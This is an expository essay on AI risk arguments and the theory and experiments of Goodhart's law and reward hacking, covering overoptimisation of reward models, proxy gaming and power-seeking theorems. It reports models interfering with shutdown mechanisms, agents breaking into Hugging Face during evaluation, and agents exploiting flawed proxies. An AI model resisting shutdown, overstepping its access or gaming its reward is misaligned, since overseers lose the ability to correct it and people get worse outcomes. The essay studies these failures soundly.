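The critics disagree about which part of the argument fails. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore denied that the imagined machine makes sense. His main target was a story in which an AI, programmed to make people happy, rewires their brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. In the story, the machine is intelligent enough to be unstoppable, yet it believes that benevolence could mean doing this to people against their will. Loosemore observed that most people would take the plan as a sign of insanity if a human proposed it.

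He was building on an earlier dispute between Yudkowsky and Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist. Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that used a neural network to recognise smiling faces and filled the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that this machine was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but couldn't tell a tiny smiley face from a human face. Yudkowsky answered that Hibbard was picturing a ghost in the machine, an agent that reads its own code, sees what the programmer must have meant and corrects the mistake. The machine makes its decisions by running the code, so there is no separate agent inside it to interpret the code as instructions.

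Yudkowsky is right that a machine can understand an intention without being guided by it. The machine working on the conjecture might predict that its owners would be appalled to learn about the stolen computers. That prediction is part of its model of the world, but it ranks its plans by their chance of producing a proof. Understanding its owners better would even help it with the fourth plan, because it would know what might alarm them.

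Loosemore had a good answer, though. A designer can build the understanding into the machine's decisions by adding code that checks with the programmers whenever a plan seems to conflict with what they intended. Yudkowsky called this an extremely good idea, but objected that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains so that they approved. Loosemore asked why the machine hadn't checked with them before rewiring their brains. He thought Yudkowsky had tacitly assumed that efficiency overrides everything else, when a designer could rank it lower.

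Yudkowsky and Loosemore were describing different designs. Yudkowsky's machine scores an outcome, the programmers' eventual approval, and rewiring brains is a way to get it. Loosemore's machine must get permission before it acts, so rewiring people to get their permission would already break that rule. His design avoids this failure, but the machine still has to recognise which actions need permission and ask for it honestly, and neither is trivial. Loosemore showed that a designer can include a safeguard, which is compatible with the original warning. He attributed to Omohundro the conviction that every AI will turn into a "gobbling psychopath" however well people design it, but the Omohundro passage he quoted begins "Without special precautions".

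Loosemore also argued that the stories assume a particular kind of AI, which reasons with explicit logical statements and treats its own conclusions as beyond question. He preferred a design in which many small elements settle together under many weak constraints, so that no single badly written goal could control the whole. He pointed out that there were no working general intelligences of the logical type, while the roughly seven billion people alive were all examples of the other type. Today's language models are neural networks, closer to his preferred design, and they do interpret most requests in context. This is evidence against the crudest versions of the literal genie, but it doesn't show what such a network will do when training rewards it for a score. Many of the humans he counted as examples have also sought power at other people's expense.

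Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, raised a related objection based on psychology. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she doubted that anyone could build superhuman intelligence separately and then give it any goal. In humans, intelligence appears to be closely integrated with emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense. On this view, a machine with enough common sense to take over the Earth would probably also see that doing so to make paperclips is absurd.

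Mitchell's claim is about general intelligence, so chess engines, which are extremely good at one thing and have no common sense, aren't a counterexample. Bostrom takes the opposing view, which he calls the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, a paperclip maximiser is possible, but it doesn't follow that anyone is likely to build one. Mitchell may be right that broad competence tends to bring human-like aims. But such aims would be only partly reassuring, and the argument about means applies to ordinary goals as well as absurd ones.

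### Fetching the coffee

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, argued in 2019 that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. He said that evolution gave humans this drive because they are social animals, and that nobody needs to build it into a machine. In a public exchange on Facebook, Russell replied with the example of a robot whose only reward is for fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human. The robot's best policy is to press the button, however small the chance that the human will intervene.

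The calculation is short. Let the coffee be worth R, let p be the probability that the human switches the robot off, and let c be the cost that the objective puts on pressing the button. Without pressing, the robot expects (1 − p)R. If it presses, it expects R − c. It should press whenever

pR > c.

In Russell's example c is zero, so any positive p is enough. He was right that this requires no hatred and no survival instinct.

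LeCun answered that nobody competent would leave c at zero. He pointed out that the robot has no reason to preserve itself once it has delivered the coffee, and said one would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without any safeguards. He said engineers could also add new terms as bad behaviour came to light. He also thought instrumental goals were much weaker than built-in ones, and gave orangutans as an example of intelligent, mostly solitary animals that don't try to dominate one another.

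Orangutans are weak evidence, since an orangutan has little to gain from an empire. The proposal to add safeguards is more serious. By the inequality, the penalty c has to exceed pR, so a penalty that works for coffee may fail when the machine is pursuing something worth a million times as much. The designers also need a suitable penalty for every other harmful method the machine might discover, including methods nobody has thought of.

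Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, tried to measure how much designers would have to specify. They studied objectives that score only outcomes. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a machine for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, but they also leave the choice of method to the machine. The alternative is to score actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate people.

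Marklund and colleagues measure how many bits the machine's objective conveys about what the designers really want. This number can't exceed the length of the message the designers send. For example, if the designers teach the machine by choosing between pairs of outcomes, each choice conveys at most one bit. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable machine produces catastrophic results unless the number of bits is impractically large.

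The researchers call an outcome catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between the outcomes two robots would produce. The first is controlled by an untrained neural network and will probably fall over and lie there, leaving the world as it was. The second is superintelligent and maximises the output of an untrained network, so it would rearrange the world to suit a meaningless score. In this model, danger comes from competence. The researchers give the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid, which would struggle even to get a change accepted if it acted at random.

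This conclusion depends heavily on its assumptions. Marklund and colleagues assume that almost all possible outcomes are worth close to nothing to people, that the present state of the world is far better than a typical one, and that the machine maximises its objective exactly. Someone who thinks that human wishes are easier to summarise, or that real systems stop well short of the maximum, can accept the mathematics without expecting a catastrophe. Marklund and colleagues also show that limiting capability by the right amount both avoids disaster and gives valuable results.

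Their theorem is about a fixed objective, so it doesn't rule out LeCun's other suggestion, to correct the objective as problems appear. That works only if the machine allows the correction. A machine of the kind Omohundro described would resist a change to its objective, much as the coffee robot resists being switched off. Engineers routinely correct systems that people can still stop and retrain, and this works well. The dispute is about whether they will find the important faults while people can still stop and retrain the machine.

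### From useful power to disaster

Philosophers have questioned the last step, from the claim that power is useful to the claim that machines will disempower people. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to ask what a rational agent would tend to do if its desires were picked at random. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. But he found no bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, because an agent with an arbitrary desire about how the world should turn out may have no use for extra resources. Gallow concluded that these biases give at best weak support to the view that superintelligence will probably lead to catastrophe.

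David Thorstad, in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), found several problems with the leading theorems and argued that they don't justify the fears based on them. One gap is that a machine may prefer more options to fewer and still have no plan in which fighting for them is worthwhile. The three-state machine stays on in four cases out of six, but all it does is sit in the library or the workshop. Staying on would hurt people only if they stood in the machine's way, it could overcome them, and the gain outweighed any penalty its objective assigned to doing so.

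One reply is that people won't give machines random goals. They will ask for scientific discoveries, profits and military advantage, and money and computing power help with all of these. Machines are therefore more likely to adopt money and computing power as instrumental goals than Gallow's random desires would suggest. But developers also choose goals with safety in mind and train systems to accept correction, which makes such instrumental goals less likely. Counting shuffled rewards or drawing desires at random can't show which effect is larger.

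The evidence has to come from systems people build, and it includes real incidents, such as the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was evaluating. In tests during 2025 and 2026, some AI models interfered with a shutdown mechanism when being shut down would have stopped them from finishing a task. The instructions often left it unclear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority. Clearer wording reduced the interference in many cases but didn't always eliminate it.

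## Why does stronger search make an imperfect measure fail?

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about monetary policy. Officials in that field choose a statistic that has tracked the economy and then use it to guide policy. Goodhart observed that such a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control.

A machine that searches for a high score uses a proxy objective to guide its search. A fairly good proxy can give good results under a weak search and bad results under a strong one, even though the proxy itself hasn't changed. This is harder to explain than why a bad proxy gives bad results.

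### Three answers and one flawed score

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a case small enough to work out by hand. A language model has three possible answers to a prompt:

| Answer | Probability | True quality | Proxy score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score is 60% true quality and 40% something irrelevant, such as a confident tone, which the bad answer has in abundance.

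A developer who checked this score against the model's ordinary output would probably approve it. Score and quality have a correlation of 0.88 on that output, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The good answer scores higher than the fair one, and those two answers make up 98% of the output. A developer who reads 30 ordinary answers has a 55% chance of never seeing the bad one.

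Now let the machine draw n answers and keep the one with the highest score. The bad answer wins whenever it turns up at all, which has a chance of 1 − 0.98^n. The fair answer wins only if all n draws are fair, a chance of 0.49^n, and the good answer wins in every other case. Weighting each quality by its chance gives an average true quality of

0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98^n − 0.3 × 0.49^n.

| n | Good | Fair | Bad | Average score | Average quality |
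| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 86% | 6% | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 19 | 68% | 0% | 32% | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 13% | 0% | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Quality peaks at n = 4. By n = 19 the search does worse than no search, and by n = 100 it returns the bad answer nearly nine times in ten.

Each extra draw roughly halves the chance that every draw is fair, so the search quickly gets rid of the fair answer. The bad answer is rare, so the search takes longer to find it. By n = 4, the search has made almost all the gains it can from discarding fair answers, but most of the damage from finding bad ones is still to come. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the score won't notice the damage.

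Gans's own version uses training instead of best-of-n. Under the standard KL penalty, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. As λ decreases, average quality peaks at about 0.86 near λ = 0.035, then falls. Below about λ = 0.008 it is lower than with no training, and as λ approaches zero the model gives the bad answer every time.

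### Error that looks like merit

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. They often occur together.

Random error is enough to cause regressional failure. Suppose the proxy is the true value plus an independent error, and the value and the error both follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an option scores 4, value and error each contribute 2 on average, because they have the same distribution. In general, an option that scores u has an expected true value of u/2.

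Stricter selection still raises the average value here, but by less than it raises the average score. The top 1% of options by score have an average value of 1.9, and the top millionth average 3.5. Selecting directly by value would give averages of 2.7 and 4.9. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this loss as unavoidable because any inexact measure will diverge from the goal at the extremes.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest kind of failure to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. In the example, the correction is to halve every score. That makes the forecast unbiased but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the machine picks the same option. The correction changes the choice only when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose option A scores 3 on a test whose error has three times the variance of the values, and option B scores 2 on a test whose error has a third of the variance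 of the values. The value's share of the total variance is a quarter for A and three quarters for B. Multiplying each score by that share gives a predicted value of 0.75 for A and 1.5 for B, so the machine should choose B.

The online post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that regressional failure doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The objection is fair, because Goodhart described a relationship that collapses, while here the expected true value is still half the proxy score. Random error of this sort explains why the chosen option turns out worse than its score, but it can't explain why quality falls between n = 4 and n = 100.

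### When huge errors are not rare enough

The reassuring result depends on the shape of the bell curve, whose extremes become rare at an accelerating rate. A score of 10 is about 70 billion times more likely to come from a value of 5 and an error of 5 than from a 10 in one and a 0 in the other, so a very high score nearly always means that value and error are both high.

Many quantities don't follow a bell curve. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³, so that an error above 10 happens once in 1,000 cases, while values still follow a bell curve. A value of at least 5, enough to supply half of a score of 10, happens only about three times in ten million. Almost every option that scores 10 therefore has an error close to 10 and an ordinary value.

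A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that when a measure's error is heavy-tailed, selecting options that score above a threshold can become no better on average than picking at random as the threshold rises. The result requires the error to be independent of the value and to have a sufficiently heavier tail, along with some technical conditions. If the error and the value are independent and both light-tailed, and the value has no upper limit, the average value of the selected options can rise without limit.

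They also showed that a KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent the problem, because when errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can raise its average score a lot while diverging little from the original model. With the error above, the original model produces outputs that score over a million about once in 10^18 attempts. Suppose a new policy produces them once in 100,000 attempts and otherwise behaves as before. The average score goes up by at least 10, but the divergence is only about 0.0003 nats, compared with roughly 0.64 for best-of-four. True quality hardly changes, because 99,999 outputs in 100,000 come from the same distribution as before.

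The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open-source reward models and mostly didn't find them. The scores of 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal. They then searched for strings that would score unusually high. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only a few hundredths of a point. Their search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out heavier tails further out.

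Capping the score removes heavy tails, but the three-answer example goes wrong even though its scores are already between 0 and 1. A cap can also distort the goal. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading program that is not penalized further for losses beyond the cap.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further selection stops helping, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They took values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and varied the distribution of the measure's error. With an exponential error, which is on the border between light and heavy tails, the average value of the selected options climbs to a plateau as the cut-off rises. With a power-law error, whose tail shrinks like 1/x³, the average climbs and then falls back to where it started. This decline happens even though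 error and value are independent, because selection depends less on value as the cut-off rises, until it depends almost entirely on error.

The paper derives a rough warning from the power-law case. If the proxy's correlation with the goal is ρ, keeping a smaller fraction of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. That fraction is about half for a correlation of 0.9 and 14% for 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The warning covers one family of distributions and shouldn't serve as a general rule. For the three answers, following it would mean stopping at about the top 55%, or roughly best-of-two, when best-of-four is better. It does show that even a correlation most social scientists would consider very high gives little assurance that stronger selection will help.

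Searching harder can also make a proxy more trustworthy. If values have a much heavier tail than errors, an option with a huge score nearly always has a huge value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that the correlation between score and value among the top options then rises towards 1 as the search gets stronger.

### Errors that depend on quality

The mathematics so far has mostly treated error as independent of value, but the two are related in the three-answer example, where the score understates the good answer by 0.28 and overstates the bad one by 0.24. A search that favours overstated answers will therefore tend towards the bad one.

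Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence of this kind explains a puzzle. Gao and colleagues had seen true quality fall as they optimised against reward models, whereas independent, light-tailed error shouldn't make it fall. To see how dependence could matter, suppose the score is exact for very good and very bad options but noisy for middling ones, those within one standard deviation of the average. The noise is normal, averages zero, and has twice the standard deviation of the values. At the extremes, nearly all the highest scores then belong to middling options that got lucky. As the threshold rises, the average value of the selected options approaches 1, the top of the middling range, and goes no further. (Kwa and colleagues, whose example this is, give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1. Either way it doesn't grow without bound, as it would if the error were independent.)

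Selecting more strongly on an imperfect measure can make the outcome worse without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the measure's error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of true value, but a heavier tail for worse options. As selection tightens, the average true value of the selected options falls towards minus infinity. A developer who checked only the mean and variance of the error at each level of true value would not detect the problem.

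When error depends on value, an error with a lighter tail can make selection more harmful, contrary to the usual advice. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied a case where larger errors tend to go with lower values. Making the tail of the error lighter made the average value fall faster as selection tightened. Doubling the selection threshold cut the average value to a quarter in one setting, and to an eighth with a lighter tail. They also proved that if value and error are jointly normal and value varies more than error, average value keeps rising as selection tightens, even when the two are correlated.

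### Outside the range where anyone looked

Extremal failure occurs when a search reaches cases unlike the ones that made the proxy look reliable. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, needed leg braces to walk. He grew to 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder, which is not why ordinary tall players are tall.

Manheim and Garrabrant separate two ways for this to happen. In the first, the proxy is a simplification that is accurate only over a limited range. A curve looks straight over a short stretch, so someone who has measured only that stretch may fit a straight line to it. A search for the highest point on the line will then go beyond that stretch, to where the curve has bent away from the line. In the second, the relationship between the proxy and the goal changes at some boundary. A wind gauge may read too low once the wind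 exceeds what the gauge was built for, and no amount of data from calmer days would show by how much.

Language models reach such boundaries easily because a reward model learns from a limited set of examples. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) explains that strong optimisation moves the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. The bad answer in the three-answer example fits this description, since it makes up 2% of the original output and has the highest score.

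Extremal failure is harder to predict than regressional failure. Random error causes some loss even under weak search, and the loss changes in a regular way as search gets stronger, so a modest test gives a fair idea of the loss under stronger search. Extremal failure begins only past the boundary where the measure stops tracking the goal, which can lie well beyond anything the test reached.

### Changing the measure instead of the thing measured

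The next kind, causal failure, depends on what the machine does to raise the proxy. A head teacher who wants capable pupils can select those with high marks, and this works reasonably well. If the teacher alters the marks instead, they rise without the pupils learning anything. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a subtler case, in which pupils take two tests whose results correlate. Drilling the pupils in general exam technique improves both results, but technique was one of the reasons the results correlated, so each test may now be a poorer guide to the other.

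Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better. They expected this failure to look much like ordinary random error in their experiments.

Causal failure can happen even when people understand the original relationship correctly. For example, a planner may have a perfect map of wind speeds and put windmills wherever the wind is strongest. Enough windmills will slow the wind and make the map inaccurate.

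El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a similar effect in a recommendation system. In their model, a user's stated preference drifts towards whatever the system has already shown. The designers test 100,000 versions of the system but underestimate this drift. The test scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction, but the version that did best on the test scored only 986 for real satisfaction, while the best version scored 56,539. This is a toy model with one imaginary user, and they don't offer it as proof that real systems behave this way, but it shows that a test on past data can miss the effect a system will have on its users.

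### When somebody else wants the score

In adversarial failure, another agent with different aims knows which measure is in use and acts on that knowledge. In the standard story, which may not be true, the British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

An adversary can make selection harmful without changing the score. Suppose the adversary raises the bad answer's share of the model's output from 2% to 20%, leaving 40% each for the good and fair answers. Score and quality still correlate positively, though only at 0.24. Even one extra draw now lowers average quality, from 0.68 with no selection to 0.672 with best-of-two, and best-of-four lowers it to 0.597.

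The critic of the taxonomy found the category "adversarial" too broad to be very useful. It overlaps with the others, since an adversary works by exaggerating random errors, pushing cases past a boundary or tampering with a measure. But it adds that the errors no longer occur by chance, so their past frequency is a poor guide to their future frequency.

An ordinary search such as best-of-n can find a high-scoring bad answer without intending to. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats the gap between score and quality as a property of the proxy, whatever the optimiser intends. Intent still matters for prediction. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their models weren't capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the patterns they measured might break down once models were.

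### What the proxy leaves out

A proxy can accurately measure everything it covers and still cause harm because of what it omits. Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell analysed this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, people care about many attributes of the world, the machine's objective includes only some of them, and all the attributes compete for limited resources.

Suppose a hospital has a budget of 100 to spend on shorter waiting times and careful treatment. The benefit from each is the square root of the money spent on it, so each extra unit brings less than the one before. At first the hospital spends 36 on each and leaves 28 unspent, for a total benefit of 6 + 6 = 12. The hospital then has a machine manage the budget and scores the machine only on waiting times.

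The machine first spends the unspent money on waiting times. Once it has spent 64 on them, the total benefit is 8 + 6 = 14, nearly the best possible. Its score can still rise, but only if it takes money from treatment. When it has moved all of that money too, the total benefit is 10 + 0 = 10, less than the hospital had before.

The score was accurate throughout, and waiting times did matter. The decline began when the machine ran out of ways to improve waiting times without making something else worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the conditions under which endlessly optimising any incomplete proxy makes total benefit arbitrarily low. The hospital's loss is limited because the benefit is a square root, which falls only to zero when spending does. If the benefit were a logarithm, the loss would grow without limit as spending approached zero.

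Leaving an attribute out of the measure is harmless if it needs none of the resources that the measured attributes use. A rule that treatment must keep its 36 would also have stopped the hospital's machine at 14, if somebody had thought to include treatment. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people could instead revise the proxy as the machine works. In the hospital, somebody would have to notice the neglected patients and still be able to change the score.

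### How rare is an unhackable proxy?

These failures raise the question of whether a proxy could be safe without being a copy of the true objective. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues gave a strict definition. A proxy is hackable over a set of policies if switching from one policy in the set to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. Otherwise, the proxy is unhackable.

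They proved that an unhackable proxy is almost impossible over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random. Such a proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant and so expresses no preference.

The three answers show why. Suppose the developer notices the flaw and lowers the bad answer's score from 0.64 to 0.30. The proxy now ranks all three answers correctly, and yet it is still hackable. Compare two policies:

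| Policy | Average score | Average quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good half the time, bad half the time | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Always fair | 0.48 | 0.60 |

Switching from the mixture to the fair answer raises the score and lowers the quality, because the scores rank the answers correctly but space them wrongly. In true quality, the step from fair to good is one and a half times the step from bad to fair, but in the new scores it is the smaller of the two. Whenever the ratio of these steps differs between score and quality, there is some mixture of good and bad that the proxy scores too low or too high relative to fair. With the other two scores fixed, the ratios match only if the bad answer scores about 0.387, and then no switch between a mixture and the fair answer can raise the score while lowering the quality.

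The general proof works the same way. A policy's average reward is the sum of the rewards for each situation and action, weighted by how often the policy leads to them. If a machine can adjust those frequencies slightly in any direction, some adjustment will raise the average under one reward measure and lower it under another, unless one measure is a rescaled version of the other.

The theorem establishes that a harmful switch exists somewhere among the policies, but a search may never make that switch, so the theorem does not imply that almost every proxy leads to disaster. With the corrected scores, a machine free to choose any policy would always give the good answer, which is also what people want. It would make the harmful switch only if better policies were unavailable, for instance if it could choose only between the two in the table. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* uses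 "reward hacking" more narrowly than the theorem does, for cases where optimisation actually shifts a system towards outputs that score higher but are worse.

Skalse and colleagues also found that the standard is easier to meet with fewer policies. For any finite set of policies that behave differently, there are unhackable proxies that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. For example, if the machine must always give the same answer, it has three policies to choose from, and the corrected scores are unhackable.

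### When more search does no harm

A proxy that ranks every option correctly does no harm under best-of-n, however large n becomes. The machine replaces its current answer only when a new draw scores higher, and if the ranking is right, that draw really is better. With the bad answer's score at 0.30, average quality rises from 0.743 to 0.880 at n = 4, then approaches 0.9. This holds even if the scores themselves are badly wrong, as long as the ranking is right. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that exceeds the true reward by the same amount for every answer. If a machine is choosing among whole policies rather than single answers, the proxy has to rank the policies correctly. Skalse and colleagues studied this harder condition.

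A proxy that ranks answers wrongly doesn't always make true quality rise and then fall. Wahi reports that Khalaf and colleagues identified four possible courses for true quality as n grows: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement. The first three have already appeared in versions of the three-answer example. For the last, suppose the model gives an ordinary answer 78% of the time (quality 0.6), a bad one 20% of the time (quality 0.4) and an excellent one 2% of the time (quality 0.9). The proxy ranks the excellent answer first but mistakenly ranks the bad one above the ordinary one. Average quality starts at 0.566 and falls as bad answers replace ordinary ones. It is lowest at n = 7, at 0.501, so a developer who limited the search to seven draws would get the worst average result. By n = 100 it reaches 0.834.

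So an imperfect proxy isn't enough to show that a stronger search will do harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the same point and recommends testing a proxy under the selection pressure it will face in use. In the example with three answers, that means reading the winners of best-of-100 draws rather than a sample of ordinary output, because the bad answer appears in 87% of the winners but only 2% of ordinary output.

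Limiting the search often helps too, as in the theorem of Marklund and colleagues. Quantilisers, which pick at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary actions, rely on a similar idea. It is hard to know where to set the limit. In Gans's example, the best limit is n = 4, but the average score keeps rising smoothly past it, so only someone who can measure true quality separately would know that the search had gone too far.

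## What happens in experiments when optimisation is increased?

To find where a search goes too far, experimenters increase the optimisation pressure in steps and measure both the proxy score and true quality at each step. If true quality means what people prefer, measuring it takes many human judgements at each step, because the differences between steps are small. Gao and colleagues avoided this by using a model instead of people to judge quality, and later researchers have copied their method.

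### A model in place of people

The stand-in was a reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), called the gold model, whose scores were treated as the truth. A language model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote two answers to each prompt, and the gold model labelled the one it scored higher as better. This gave 100,000 comparisons. Gao and colleagues set aside a tenth for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised the language model's answers against a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

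The gold score first rose and then fell, and they fitted a formula to the curve for each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let R be the average gold score, counted from the starting model's average. For best-of-n,

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d(α − β log d).

The constant α sets the rise, and β sets the decline that eventually overtakes it. Both constants differ between methods and between proxies. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal failure, in which the search reaches answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

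With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score for best-of-n is d − 0.25d². Its slope, 1 − 0.5d, reaches zero at d = 2, so the score peaks at a divergence of d² = 4 nats, which takes about 147 draws.

| n | Divergence (nats) | d | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

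Six draws achieve about three quarters of the possible gain, and 60,000 draws do worse than six. In general, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning, the slope is zero where log d = α/β − 1. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, that puts the peak at d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, with a gold score of 1.36. The whole gain disappears at about 55 nats, 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. With best-of-n it disappears at four times the divergence at the peak. (The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues kept it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.)

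They chose both formulas by trying candidates on their own data, so a good fit to those data proves little. The best-of-n formula has stronger support, because they chose it when they had results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 well.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly the same for proxies of all sizes, while β fell smoothly as proxy size increased. In the example above, lowering β only from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the gold score's peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises the score there from 1.36 to 1.79.

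More training data helped too, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues compared their usual language model with a larger one of 6 billion parameters. The larger model gave better answers to begin with and gained less from optimisation. The researchers had thought it might exploit the proxy sooner, but both models peaked at almost the same divergence. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

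The search method also changes the curve of gold score against divergence. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

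Gao and colleagues also used their formula to predict what would happen if developers retrained the reward model on fresh judgements during training. If training covers a distance d in k equal stages, each with a new and equally good reward model, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single stage. Going from one stage to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. This result was calculated, not measured, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports that retraining slows overoptimisation, with diminishing returns.

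### When the truth is another model

One question in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten draws, the answer with the highest proxy score was "A sponge". With 100 draws, it was a description of a tornado, and with 30,000, a description of a pothole.

| n | Answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | Sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | Tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
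| 30,000 | Pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold score for this riddle falls and then recovers, so the smooth curves appear only after averaging over many questions. The larger problem is that the gold model scored the pothole above the sponge. Most people who know the riddle would prefer the sponge, and by their judgement the search never recovered.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't detect overoptimisation caused by a mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also warn that the gold model and the proxies may have a lot in common, and all use the same GPT-3 architecture. If both give confident wording too high a score, for example, a search that exploits this will raise the gold score as well. With people as judges, the peak could therefore come earlier and be lower than in the experiment's curves.

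The decline also appears when humans, rather than a model, are the judges. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites a 2020 study by Stiennon and colleagues in which human judges found that optimising too hard against a learned reward model made summaries worse.

### More capable agents and sudden falls

Pan and colleagues ran their experiments in simulations where they wrote both the true reward and the proxy, so they did not need a gold model. They trained agents on nine flawed proxies across four tasks: controlling traffic, setting COVID restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes and playing the Atari game Riverraid. To make the agents more capable, they mainly enlarged their neural networks, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the task.

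| Task | Proxies | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Insulin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Riverraid | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In one of the traffic tasks, the agent controls cars that join a highway from a ramp. The true objective is a short average journey time, and the proxy is a high average speed. Small networks learned to let the cars merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp. To see why this scores better on the proxy, suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp. If the car merges, all ten travel at 50 km/h. If it stays on the ramp, the other nine travel at 60 km/h and the average speed rises to 54 km/h, but the stopped car never finishes its journey.

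Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change of behaviour a phase transition. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have seen cars merging normally and had little warning. Checking the correlation between the two rewards would not have helped much either, because in most of the tasks it stayed positive even when the agent was exploiting the proxy. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted one, but each of the three detectors they reported did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one of five tests.

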